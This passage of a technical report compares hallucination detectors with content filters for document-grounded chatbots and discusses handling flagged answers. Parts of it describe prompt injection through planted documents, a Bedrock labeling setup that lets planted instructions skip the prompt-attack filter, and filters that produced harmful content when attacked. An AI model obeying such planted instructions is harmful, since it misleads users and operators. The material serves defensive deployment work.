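On RAGTruth's original labels, the larger LettuceDetect had a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 78.1%. These figures imply that it flagged about 920 responses, about 740 of them correctly, and missed about 200 faulty ones. RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many faulty responses, or roughly 1,580. LettuceDetect's scores there imply about 950 flags, about 860 of them correct, and about 720 missed faulty responses. The number of flags is nearly the same, but under the new labels some false alarms count as correct flags and hundreds more faulty responses count as missed.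 The comparison is approximate because the scores come from two papers, which may have used different versions of LettuceDetect.

Recall on RAGTruth++ is even lower, at 23.3%, partly because RAGTruth++ leaves out the venue overviews, the task on which LettuceDetect does best.

Many of the newly labeled errors are subtle. In one source, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew members), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew." In another, the model changed the plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe." Of the 3,540 spans the researchers added, 39% are generalizations that go beyond the source, 25% are numerical or logical inconsistencies, and 18% present an inference as fact. An operator may tolerate some unsupported generalizations, in which case the stricter labels would overstate how many errors it needs to catch.

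RT4CHART's high recall comes with many false alarms. About 59% of the responses in RAGTruth-Enhance are faulty, so flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.74, higher than LettuceDetect's 0.681 or HHEM's 0.724. RT4CHART scores 0.845, but its precision and recall imply that it flags about 37% of the clean responses. If 50 of 1,000 answers (5%) were faulty, it would catch 46 of them and raise about 360 false alarms, so about 11% of its flags would be right. LettuceDetect would catch 27 and raise about 77 false alarms, so about 26% of its flags would be right. The new labels may also favor RT4CHART, since it and the relabeling both relied on a language model.

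### When a language model writes the labels

Labeling a test set with a language model is faster than labeling it by hand, but it can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on TRIVIA+, their dataset of 3,224 examples based on sources such as Wikipedia and medical documents. They compared human labels with labels from a language model, which were 74.9% accurate. A judge prompt with three worked examples had an F1 of 0.929 on the model's labels but 0.692 on the human ones. A judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels, so those mistakes count as correct answers.

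Human annotators make mistakes too. The same researchers trained 18 annotators and found that each was about 77% accurate alone, while labels that two annotators agreed on were 89% accurate, so they collected up to six labels per sentence.

People disagree even more about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov used 154 examples from Mu-SHROOM, another dataset with marked spans. They scored each annotator's marks as if they were a detector's, using the majority of the other annotators as the correct answer. The average character-overlap F1 was 0.653. A detector with a similar score on that dataset would therefore agree with the group about as well as a single annotator does.

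### Long documents, new subjects and other languages

Chen and colleagues also divided TRIVIA+ by source length. All six detectors had a lower F1 on sources of more than 5,000 characters (about 800 words) than on sources of under 1,000 characters. A plain judge prompt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell least, from 0.712 to 0.621. SelfCheckGPT with the same model fell from 0.739 to 0.508, and the fine-tuned detector fell from 0.725 to 0.504. F1 also depends on how common errors are in each group, so length may not explain the whole drop.

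Some detectors can't process long sources. ReDeEP, which reads a model's attention and hidden states, failed on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses. Blue Guardrails had to leave out 39% of PlaceboBench when testing Azure, which couldn't handle sources longer than 55,000 characters. A live system needs a rule for answers that the detector can't process, and its logs should count them as unchecked.

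A detector's accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of text. Half the examples in HalluMix are faulty, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. These are some of the accuracies Emery and colleagues report by source.

| Source | Quotient | MiniCheck 7B | Lynx 8B | Azure | HHEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence pairs (SNLI) | 88.5% | 88.0% | 69.9% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
| Questions that require arithmetic or dates (DROP) | 80.6% | 76.6% | 87.8% | 70.8% | 47.8% |
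| Questions on medical research (PubMedQA) | 62.4% | 57.2% | 92.8% | 59.6% | 67.0% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 75.3% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| Government report summaries | 59.7% | 50.9% | 94.3% | 50.0% | 91.5% |

MiniCheck and Quotient's tool check one sentence at a time, and on long summaries they flag nearly everything. Emery and colleagues think isolated sentences lose the context that shows what they refer to. Lynx and HHEM read the whole text and do much better on long summaries. But the faulty summaries in HalluMix belong to a different document, and a model that reads the whole text can easily detect such a large mismatch. The same model might still miss one wrong figure in an otherwise accurate summary of a government report.

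The researchers also suspect that some detectors were trained on parts of these public datasets. If so, their scores on those parts are too high, and they would do worse on an operator's own documents.

Much less evidence exists for languages other than English. In a TU Wien thesis, *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG Applications*, Verdha (2025) describes detection research as mostly English and annotated data in other languages as scarce. RAGTruth and both of its later sets of labels are in English. A company with a German support chat therefore can't tell from an English score how many errors its detector will miss, even if the vendor lists German as supported.

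### How often do current models make errors?

The base rate in the first table depends on the model and the task, and recent measurements range from 0% to 65%.

On PlaceboBench, between 24% and 65% of each model's answers contained unsupported content. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the models tested, according to AI-Radar's *Benchmark di allucinazione Kimi K2.5 supera Opus 4.6 nel settore farmaceutico*. It tended to add clinical protocols or tests that were not in the documents, probably to make its answers more complete. A more capable model can therefore have a higher base rate of unsupported content if it writes fuller answers.

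GPT-5.2 ranked first on Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark in March 2026 with a score of 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. The benchmark also disqualifies unhelpful answers, so the other 24% is not purely a grounding error rate.

Error rates are much lower on a narrower task. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about figures that did not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented a figure. GPT-5.5 answered correctly 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The test covers one kind of invention, so a model could pass it and still misread figures that are in the document.

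Models that have to find their own sources make more errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search was wrong about 30% of the time, and GPT-5.2 Thinking was wrong 38.2% of the time. A support chat that answers from a few help pages has an easier task, so its error rate may be quite different.

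No published test shows that 5% is the right figure for a support chat. All of these models except Claude Fable 5 are well behind the current ones. The harder questions in PlaceboBench and HalluHard probably produce more errors than routine customer questions.

Some published rates come from a detector instead of human annotators. Vectara ranks language models by how often its own detector gives their summaries a score below 0.5. A rate measured this way combines real errors with the detector's mistakes:

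measured rate = r·b + f·(1 − b)

A detector with a recall of 78.5% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 13.4% of answers from a model that is wrong 5% of the time. It would still flag 10% of answers from a model that never made an error. On a leaderboard that ranks models by how often they are flagged, small differences between good models may therefore reflect how often the detector wrongly flags each model's writing style.

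The errors that remain in better models are also likely to be harder to catch. The Grounding Probes' F1 fell to about 0.40 on responses from RAGTruth's two most accurate models. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), a judge using the same prompt on two datasets had a balanced accuracy of 75.1% to 81.6% on RAGTruth's three tasks but 65.2% on FaithBench. FaithBench's summaries come from newer models, but its articles are also deliberately difficult.

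### Measuring a detector on live traffic

Published scores vary so much that an operator has to measure its detector on its own answers. Checking a sample of flagged answers gives the precision but not the recall, because the errors the detector missed are all among the answers it didn't flag. Customer complaints don't reveal most of these errors, since a customer who reads an invented fee usually can't tell that it's wrong.

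The operator therefore needs a random sample of flagged answers and another of unflagged ones. Suppose a support chatbot gives 20,000 answers in a month, and reviewers check 200 flagged answers and 400 unflagged ones.

| | Answers in the month | Checked | Faulty in the sample | Estimated faulty in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 70 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 18,000 | 400 | 6 | 270 |
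| Total | 20,000 | 600 | 76 | 970 |

Precision is 70 out of 200, or 35%. Recall is 700 out of 970, or 72%, and the base rate is 970 out of 20,000, or 4.9%. Calculating recall directly from the samples, as 70 out of 76, would give 92%, which is too high because the reviewers checked one in ten flagged answers but only one in 45 unflagged ones. Each error in the unflagged sample therefore represents about 45 errors in the month's traffic, compared with about ten for each error in the flagged sample.

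The recall estimate is also much less certain than the precision estimate. With 70 faulty answers in a sample of 200 flagged ones, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 28% to 42%. Finding six errors in 400 unflagged answers is consistent with about 100 to 580 missed errors in the month, so recall could be anywhere from 55% to 88%. Even if the reviewers had found no errors in the 400, there could still be up to about 135 in the month, because the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n when none are found in n answers. Extra checking time is therefore better spent on unflagged answers.

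If the detector returns a score, the operator can split the unflagged answers into those just below the flagging threshold and the rest, and check a larger share of the first group, where errors should be more common. The operator then has to estimate the number of errors in each group separately and add the two estimates.

Reviewers should see the question, the answer and the same passages the model received, but not the detector's verdict, which could sway them. Their mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample. If they wrongly mark 2% of the clean answers there as faulty, they add about eight false errors to the six real ones, and estimated recall falls from 72% to about 53%. A second reviewer should check at least every unflagged answer that the first marks as faulty, and a random selection of the others to estimate how many errors the first misses. A language model can suggest answers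 for a closer look, but the results on TRIVIA+ are a good reason not to let it assign the final labels.

If the operator uses these answers to choose a new threshold, it needs a separate set to test that threshold, because a threshold usually performs better on the answers it was chosen to fit than on new ones. The operator should also separate results by language, topic and document length where there are enough answers, since an average recall of 72% could hide a recall of 40% on long contracts.

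The estimates are no longer reliable once the operator changes the model, the prompt, the search step or the detector, because any of these can change which errors occur and which ones the detector catches. Yu and colleagues suggest rerunning the same test questions after each change. RT4CHART costs about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini, so rerunning 2,000 questions would cost about $20. A rerun can quickly show whether the number of flags has jumped, but people have to label a new model's answers before the operator can tell how many of those flags are right.

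## How do content filters differ from hallucination detectors?

A content filter looks for harmful or forbidden material in users' questions and a model's answers. Most closed models that companies sell through an online interface come with some built-in protection of this kind (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*). A content filter will miss most hallucinations (here, content that the source documents do not support) because it doesn't compare the answer with the documents.

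### From word lists to classifiers

The simplest filter blocks any text that contains a word from a list, an option Amazon's Bedrock still offers. This method is fast and predictable, but it ignores context. A list with "kill" on it blocks "How do I kill a frozen program?" and lets through a threat that uses none of the listed words.

Newer filters are language models trained to classify text using a written list of harms. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) give OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard as typical examples in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. Both sort prompts and answers into fixed categories, such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. Bedrock's categories are hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, Turbot's documentation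 for a tool that manages cloud settings.

A content filter built on a language model often writes just "safe" or "unsafe", but an operator can still get a score from it. The filter in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) takes its confidence from the probability of the first token it writes. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. The operator can then set a threshold on the score, as with a hallucination detector.

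A fixed list limits what these filters can find. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that the filters can miss subtle harm, implicit bias and content in other languages, and that their thresholds can lead to needless refusals.

### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in 2025, and *UniGuard* (2026) still uses it and Llama Guard 3 as standard baselines. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that cover 119 languages and dialects. The main version reads a set of instructions, the list of harms and the conversation, then outputs a severity level and a category for the latest message. If that message is an answer, the model also outputs whether the chatbot refused the request.

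The list has nine categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods, copyright violation and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attempt to override a model's instructions, so this category applies only to prompts.

The severity levels are safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" is for texts that one operator would allow and another would not. To find such texts, the team split its training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Both models then classified the second half, and the team labeled a text controversial if they disagreed on it. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. An operator can run the filter in strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them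 as safe.

The training set has 1.19 million examples. Some come in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model doesn't learn to treat "how to make" as a warning sign.

The table gives average F1 scores on seven English test sets of prompts and seven of answers. The strict and loose averages are calculated from the report's scores for each test.

| Filter | Prompts | Answers |
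|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode on each test | 90.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, always strict | 86.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, always loose | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.0% | 74.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9% | 67.5% |

The report's headline score of 90.0% on prompts takes the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes on each test. An operator has to choose one mode, and in either one Qwen3Guard scores about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard. On answers, Qwen3Guard beats the other filters in both modes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a company's paper on its own models, has since reported averages of 90.9% and 92.1% on the same seven prompt tests, with models of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

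The mode matters so much because the test sets define harm differently. Qwen3Guard 8B scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode on the Aegis test set, but 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Groundedness checks can also be strict or lenient, like Bedrock's two tiers, but both tiers compare the answer with the same document.

### Filtering an answer while the model writes it

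The main version of Qwen3Guard needs a complete message, so an operator using it on a streamed answer would have to resubmit the growing text repeatedly. The streaming version instead adds two small classifiers to the last layer of the network, one to check the prompt and one to check each token of the answer as it arrives. The filter raises a flag only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial, so that a single token can't stop an answer.

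To train it, the team needed to know where each harmful answer first becomes harmful. They cut the answer off after each token, had several language models continue it, and ran the main version of Qwen3Guard on the results. If it classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, a larger language model assessed the text up to the cut. The team took the first token flagged by both checks as the point where the answer becomes harmful.

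The streaming version scores two to three F1 points lower than the main version on answers. At 8 billion parameters, it averages 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for the main version. In 813 answers, human annotators marked the first sentence that was unsafe or controversial, and the filter's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. An application can therefore usually cut off a harmful answer within a sentence of where the harm begins.

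### One leaflet, four answers

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions using the leaflet for a fictional sleeping medicine. The leaflet says to take one tablet at bedtime and never more than one in 24 hours. It also says the tablets taste bitter, dissolve in water for people who have trouble swallowing, and take effect within 30 minutes.

The first two answers in the table are possible replies to a patient who asks how many tablets to take. The other two are replies to someone who has written that they want to secretly sedate another person. The last two columns show what each check does if it works as intended.

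| Answer | Description | Content filter | Groundedness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take one tablet at bedtime." | Harmless and grounded | Passes | Passes |
| "Take two tablets at bedtime." | Looks harmless, but the dose is wrong | Passes | Flags |
| "The tablets dissolve in water and take effect within 30 minutes." | Harmful but grounded | Flags | Passes |
| "The tablets dissolve in water and have no taste." | Harmful and ungrounded | Flags | Flags |

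"Take two tablets at bedtime" would be correct for many medicines, and nothing in its wording is suspicious. If the pharmacy replaced the leaflet with one that recommends two tablets, the groundedness check should reverse its verdicts on the first two answers, but the filter's verdicts would stay the same because it doesn't receive the leaflet.

The third answer repeats the leaflet accurately, so a groundedness check should not flag it. It would be a helpful reply to a patient who has trouble swallowing. It is harmful here only because of what the user asked, so the filter needs the question as well as the answer. Qwen3Guard takes the whole conversation as input, but an operator who sends a filter only the answer will probably miss cases like this.

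### Has anyone tested a harm filter on hallucinations?

No one appears to have published a test of a standard filter, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, on a hallucination dataset. The closest work is Ronchetti's *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026), which applies one method, kNNGuard, to both content filtering and hallucination detection. kNNGuard needs no training. An operator supplies 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable examples, and the software classifies a new text by a weighted vote of the 13 examples most similar to it.

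Ronchetti used harmful and harmless examples for one test, and supported and unsupported answers for the other. The second test used HaluBench, where each text consists of a passage, a question and an answer. One version of kNNGuard measures similarity with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81 on harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, but only 0.46 to 0.56 on HaluBench, which is close to guessing. It did no better on HaluBench texts short enough for the embedding model to process in full.

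This is probably because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. Violent texts have similar embeddings, but a passage followed by "one tablet" also has almost the same embedding as that passage followed by "two tablets". Harmful subject matter also tends to run through a whole text, while an unsupported claim may take up one sentence of a long text. When Ronchetti scored only the first, middle or last 256 tokens of the long harmful prompts, each piece gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88.

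Another version of kNNGuard uses the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter language model, which reads the passage and the answer together. Its AUROC was 0.99 on short HaluBench texts, but this probably overstates its accuracy because the reference examples came from HaluEval, whose artificial errors other detectors also find almost perfectly. AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.60 on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. Adding longer reference examples raised it only to 0.61, while similar changes brought the score on long harmful prompts to 0.83.

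These results show that a method can work for detecting harm but fail at checking groundedness. Ronchetti gave kNNGuard new examples for each task, so we can't infer from the results how Llama Guard would score on HaluBench. A filter trained only on harm would probably do no better than the embeddings, because it isn't trained to compare an answer with a passage.

### Differences in use

| | Content filter | Groundedness check |
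|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt, or a prompt and its answer | An answer, its source documents and usually the question |
| Label | Harm category and severity, under a written policy | Supported or unsupported, sometimes with the words marked |
| Base rate | Usually very low in answers from current models | From almost none to more than half, depending on the task |
| Adversary | Users who try to get around it | Usually none, unless someone plants a false document |
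| Delay | Short, since the text is short | Longer with long documents |
| Streaming | Can stop an answer partway | Usually needs a complete sentence or answer |
| Usual action | Block | Depends on the error |

Researchers have trouble collecting harmful answers because ordinary chat models seldom produce them. The Qwen team therefore used models without safety training to write unsafe answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an early Mistral model in *ExpGuard* for the same reason.

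Like hallucination detectors, content filters can raise mostly false alarms when the base rate is low. On benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard prompt filter catches 90.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful. The filter would catch about 90 of them and raise about 4,300 false alarms, so about 2% of its flags would be right. The false-alarm rate in deployment is probably lower, because benchmarks often include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and most customers' questions don't resemble harmful prompts.

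A content filter also has to deal with people who reword their requests until one gets through. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects the filters' training data included the public prompts. Two other filters sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

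Hallucinations don't adapt to the detector in this way, so an operator who measures a groundedness check on last month's answers can expect similar results this month if the model, documents and questions haven't changed much. A filter's score from last month is less useful for predicting how it will handle a new attack.

The groundedness check is slower mainly because it has to process the source documents as well as the answer. At Bedrock's maximum lengths, the source is 20 times as long as the answer. Groundedness is also harder to check while an answer is streaming, because the end of a sentence can change whether the source supports it. If a leaflet allows a second tablet only on a doctor's advice, "You can take a second tablet" is wrong alone but correct when followed by "if your doctor has told you to." A check that stopped the answer after "tablet" would raise a false alarm.

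Content filters and hallucination detectors also differ in language coverage. Qwen3Guard 8B, a content filter, has an average F1 of 77.6% on answers in 17 languages, almost the same as its English score on that test. Most groundedness research covers only English.

### When blocking makes sense

Blocking works well for an answer the user shouldn't have at all. If someone asks how to drug another person, the operator loses nothing by withholding the whole reply. Correcting the false claim about the taste would only make the fourth answer more useful to the person asking.

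An ungrounded answer is usually a reply to a legitimate question, and most of it may be right. Suppose a patient asks how to take a medicine and gets ten statements, nine of them correct and one with an invented detail about storage. Blocking the answer also removes the nine correct statements, and the patient, who still needs to know how to take the medicine, may guess or find a worse source. False alarms add to the harm by withholding good answers from people who were entitled to them.

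Even so, AWS offers the same two actions for grounding failures as for harmful content, blocking the answer or only reporting the result. Its instructions for both are on a page about handling harmful content. An operator who wants to handle a mostly correct answer differently has to build that into the application.

Some wrong answers should still be blocked. A wrong instruction such as "Take two tablets at bedtime" could injure a patient, and nine correct statements around it don't make it safer and may make it more convincing. The same applies to a false statement that two medicines are safe to combine, or that a patient with chest pain can wait until morning.

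The decision should therefore depend on what could happen if someone acts on the error. A pharmacy could block any answer with a flagged dose or drug interaction, and treat a flagged remark about packaging more leniently. This requires a detector that identifies the unsupported claim instead of only scoring the whole answer. The blocking message should tell the patient where to find the dose, such as the printed leaflet or a pharmacist.

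### Filters for specialized advice

Some harm categories cover false or dangerous advice, which brings filters closer to hallucination detectors. Qwen3Guard's political category covers the deliberate creation or spread of false information about governments, historical events or public figures. To apply it, the filter has to distinguish true claims from false ones using only what it learned in training, so it will do worst on recent events.

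ExpGuard is a filter for finance, medicine and law. Choi and colleagues argue that general filters miss harmful requests that use technical language. One of their examples is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading investors. A filter that interprets the word literally will not flag the request.

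To build ExpGuard's training data, the researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them. Three language models then assigned each text to one of 13 harm categories or marked it harmless, and the researchers kept the text only if at least two models chose the same label. Domain experts labeled a separate test set of 2,275 examples. On that test, ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers.

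One medical example gives polite, numbered instructions for administering an intravenous nutrition solution as an enema, which could cause an infection or injury. A filter trained on medical data can detect that this is dangerous for any patient, and it might also flag an absurdly high dose of a common drug. But whether the right dose is one sleeping tablet or two depends on the product, and a filter can't reliably determine that without the leaflet.

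A filter for medical advice can also be too broad. If its policy forbids all dosage advice, it will block correct instructions such as "Take one tablet at bedtime" along with the wrong dose. That policy may suit a general chatbot, but it would make the pharmacy's chatbot useless.

### One model for both checks

A single model can learn both tasks. IBM's Granite Guardian checks for harm, bias, violence, profanity and jailbreaks, as well as groundedness. The latest version, released in April 2026, replaces Granite Guardian 3.3, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*.

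Each call to the model tests one criterion. The operator sends the conversation and a written description of the problem to look for, and the model answers "yes" or "no". For groundedness, the operator also sends the source documents. Checking an answer for both harm and groundedness therefore takes two calls with different inputs, even though both use the same model.

Although the criterion is called "groundedness", it describes *ungrounded* text, so "yes" means the answer has a problem. An application that misread "yes" as "grounded" would deliver the bad answers and block the good ones.

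IBM gives an example about a 1964 film by Andy Warhol. According to the source, Jonas Mekas was born on December 24, 1922, and first showed the film on July 16, 1964. The answer mistakenly gives his birth date as the date of the first showing. Granite Guardian flags this answer with "yes", and in its optional thinking mode it also writes out the relevant sentences, the reason and the wrong words. A repair step or an employee could use that explanation, but the model's documentation warns that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

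The scores below are from IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, without thinking mode. The harm score is an F1, and the other two are balanced accuracies.

| Test | Version 3.3 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Groundedness, average of 11 datasets | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| Groundedness, RAGTruth only | 0.831 | 0.834 |

The new version is no better at either task. It mainly improves at applying rules that operators write themselves, such as a limit on the number of sentences. The groundedness scores also vary widely around their average. Balanced accuracy, which would be 0.50 for guessing, is 0.889 on one dataset but only about 0.60 on two others.

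Training one model for both tasks doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. The best MiniCheck model, a specialist about a tenth of the size, scored 74.7% on a similar collection of datasets. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that an early 8-billion-parameter version had an average AUROC of 0.854 on an older groundedness benchmark, ranking second in a comparison that included three detectors trained specifically for the task. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that early versions also took the top three places on GuardBench, a test of safety filters by researchers at the European Commission.

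The alternative is to train a separate model for each job. The pipeline in *Bridging the Safety Gap* (2025) has one for unsafe content, one for detecting and explaining hallucinations, and one for fixing them. An operator can then replace the hallucination detector without retesting the harm filter. Granite Guardian is simpler to host, but IBM trained and tested it only on English, so the pharmacy would need something else for customers who write in other languages.

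### When the source is wrong

A groundedness check can't reveal an error in the source, as with the outdated free-trial page. It can also flag a correct answer. Suppose regulators cut the recommended dose of the sleeping medicine to half a tablet, and nobody replaces the leaflet in the chatbot's collection. If the model learned the new dose in training and writes "Take half a tablet," the check flags that answer.

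If the collection contains both leaflets, a detector that scores each claim by its best-matching passage will pass either dose. The detector by Yu and colleagues lets a contradiction in one part of the source outweigh support in another, so its first check would reject both doses. Rejecting both is more useful because it alerts the operator to the conflict, but the detector can't determine which leaflet is current unless the text includes a date or version.

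Other documents are false from the start, because of a typing mistake or because someone with access to the collection planted them. A planted document can attack a chatbot by containing instructions to the model, which is called *prompt injection*, or by containing a false fact. François and colleagues list limited defenses against prompt injection among the main gaps in AI safety, particularly for systems that act on their own.

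A content filter may catch planted instructions, because text telling a model to ignore its rules looks unusual in a medicine leaflet. It is very unlikely to catch a false fact such as a wrong dose, because a sentence recommending two tablets looks like any other sentence in a leaflet. The filter passes the document, the model repeats the dose, and the groundedness check confirms that the document supports it.

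Operators therefore have to protect the documents themselves. They can restrict who may add or edit them, record where each one came from and when, and remove old versions as new ones arrive. For facts such as doses, they can also require support from a second source that someone else maintains. Copies of the same leaflet don't count, because they all contain the same mistake.

### How Bedrock treats source text

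By default, Bedrock's other filters skip the source documents used in its grounding check. With the Converse and ApplyGuardrail interfaces, the operator labels each block of text. A block labeled only `grounding_source` serves as the reference for the grounding check, but the word, topic, content, sensitive information and prompt attack filters don't check it. To have them check it too, the operator adds the label `guard_content`. With InvokeModel, the operator gets the same effect by putting the source tag inside a `guardContent` tag.

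If a document has only the first label, the prompt-attack filter will therefore not check it, and any instruction planted in it will reach the model. The operator may believe the filter checks everything the model reads, because it works normally on users' messages.

The same rule applies to the user's question. The operator labels it `query` to identify it for the grounding check. If that is its only label, the other filters skip it. An operator who adds a grounding check to an existing chatbot could therefore accidentally turn off the harm filter for users' questions. A test message that the filter should block will reveal the mistake, as long as it goes through the same code as real questions.

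Labeling every document for both purposes can produce false alarms. A content filter may flag a good medicine leaflet because it describes overdoses or lists suicidal thoughts as a side effect. The operator can reduce this problem by scanning documents when they enter the collection, so that an employee can review the flagged ones before any customer asks a question. The operator then has to rescan each document whenever someone edits it.

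## What should a system do with a flagged answer?

A flag is only a detector's estimate that the documents don't support an answer. In the earlier example, where 5% of answers had errors, 29% of the flags were right. The best action depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how serious an error would be and what caused it. Much of the research on withholding answers counts false statements instead of unsupported ones, so "wrong" in this section can mean either, depending on which the operator or the experiment counts.

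### Nine possible actions

The table applies each action to the free-trial answer, with its two contradictions and its invented priority email support.

| Action | What the customer gets | Main cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A fixed message | Loses the correct claims too, and doesn't learn why |
| Abstain with a reason | "The help pages don't mention priority support" | Still has no answer, but knows what to ask elsewhere |
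| Regenerate | A new answer from the same passages | A delay, and perhaps the same error |
| Retrieve again | An answer from new passages | A longer delay, for nothing if no document has the fact |
| Repair | The answer with the flagged claims corrected or removed | The edit may damage a correct claim |
| Ask a question | "Are you a new user?" | An extra step |
| Show with a warning | The whole answer and a caution | Has to check the answer, or ignores the caution |
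| Send to a person | A reply from an employee | A wait of minutes or days |
| Only log | The answer as written | Receives any error in it |

A system can combine these, for instance by searching again and abstaining if it still finds nothing.

Regenerating flagged answers is easy to add but can let errors through. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 80% of attempts, and the detector catches 78.5% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. If the system blocks flagged answers, 17% of customers who ask this question get a wrong answer, 18% get a right one and 65% get the blocking message. If it keeps generating until an answer passes, 49% get a wrong answer, because every new attempt is another chance for the detector to miss an error. This assumes the detector's mistakes are independent between attempts. A limit of one or two retries reduces the problem.

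### What Bedrock and NeMo offer

Amazon's Bedrock can either replace a failing answer with a preset message (the BLOCK setting) or deliver it and return the scores to the application (NONE). The operator sets this separately for grounding and relevance, so it can block ungrounded answers and only log irrelevant ones. In AWS's configuration format, each guardrail has a single message for blocked answers, so customers see the same text whether an answer failed the grounding check or was stopped by the harm filter. For any other action, the operator has to choose NONE and program the application to act on the scores.

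NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can check an answer by comparing it with two extra samples, and it can either block a flagged answer or add a warning. According to Mintlify's guide, the chatbot in blocking mode replies "I don't know the answer to that" and stops. In warning mode, it adds a sentence to the answer, such as advice to verify it independently. Neither message identifies the doubtful claim.

The guide also shows how to write a custom response to a flag. Its example logs the flag, tells the user that the chatbot isn't confident, and generates another answer, but doesn't check that answer before delivering it. If the model can't produce several answers to one request, the standard check returns "no hallucination" and logs a warning. An operator should count an answer passed this way as unchecked.

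### A rule based on costs

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong. Suppose that serving a wrong answer costs 20 units, withholding a right one costs 1, and having a person review an answer costs 0.5. Serving a right answer and withholding a wrong one cost nothing. The expected costs are:

serve = 20p

block = 1 − p

review = 0.5

The system should serve an answer if p is below 0.025, because the expected loss from serving (20p) is then lower than the loss from review (0.5). It should block the answer if p is above 0.5, because the expected loss from blocking (1 − p) is then lower than the loss from review, and send it to a reviewer if p is in between. At p = 0.2, for example, the expected loss is 4 for serving, 0.8 for blocking and 0.5 for review.

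DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that the boundary between serving and review is the only one that minimizes expected cost if the probabilities are accurate. They express it as the probability that the answer is right, which here is 1 − 0.5/20 = 0.975. An operator without reviewers should serve an answer when its probability of being wrong is below 1/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.048 and block it when the probability is higher. This is the standard formula, given in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026).

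The bands move when the costs change. The last row assumes reviewers who pass 20% of the wrong answers they see.

| Case | Serve | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer costs 20 | Below 0.025 | 0.025 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| A wrong answer costs 2 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| A wrong answer costs 1 | Below 0.5 | Never | Above 0.5 |
| A wrong answer costs 20, and reviewers miss 20% of errors | Below 0.031 | 0.031 to 0.10 | Above 0.10 |

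A wrong fee or dose might belong in the first row, and a wrong remark about packaging in the second or third. Some research implicitly uses the third row. For example, *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) scores a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, so answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. A pharmacy system tuned to that score would answer far too often.

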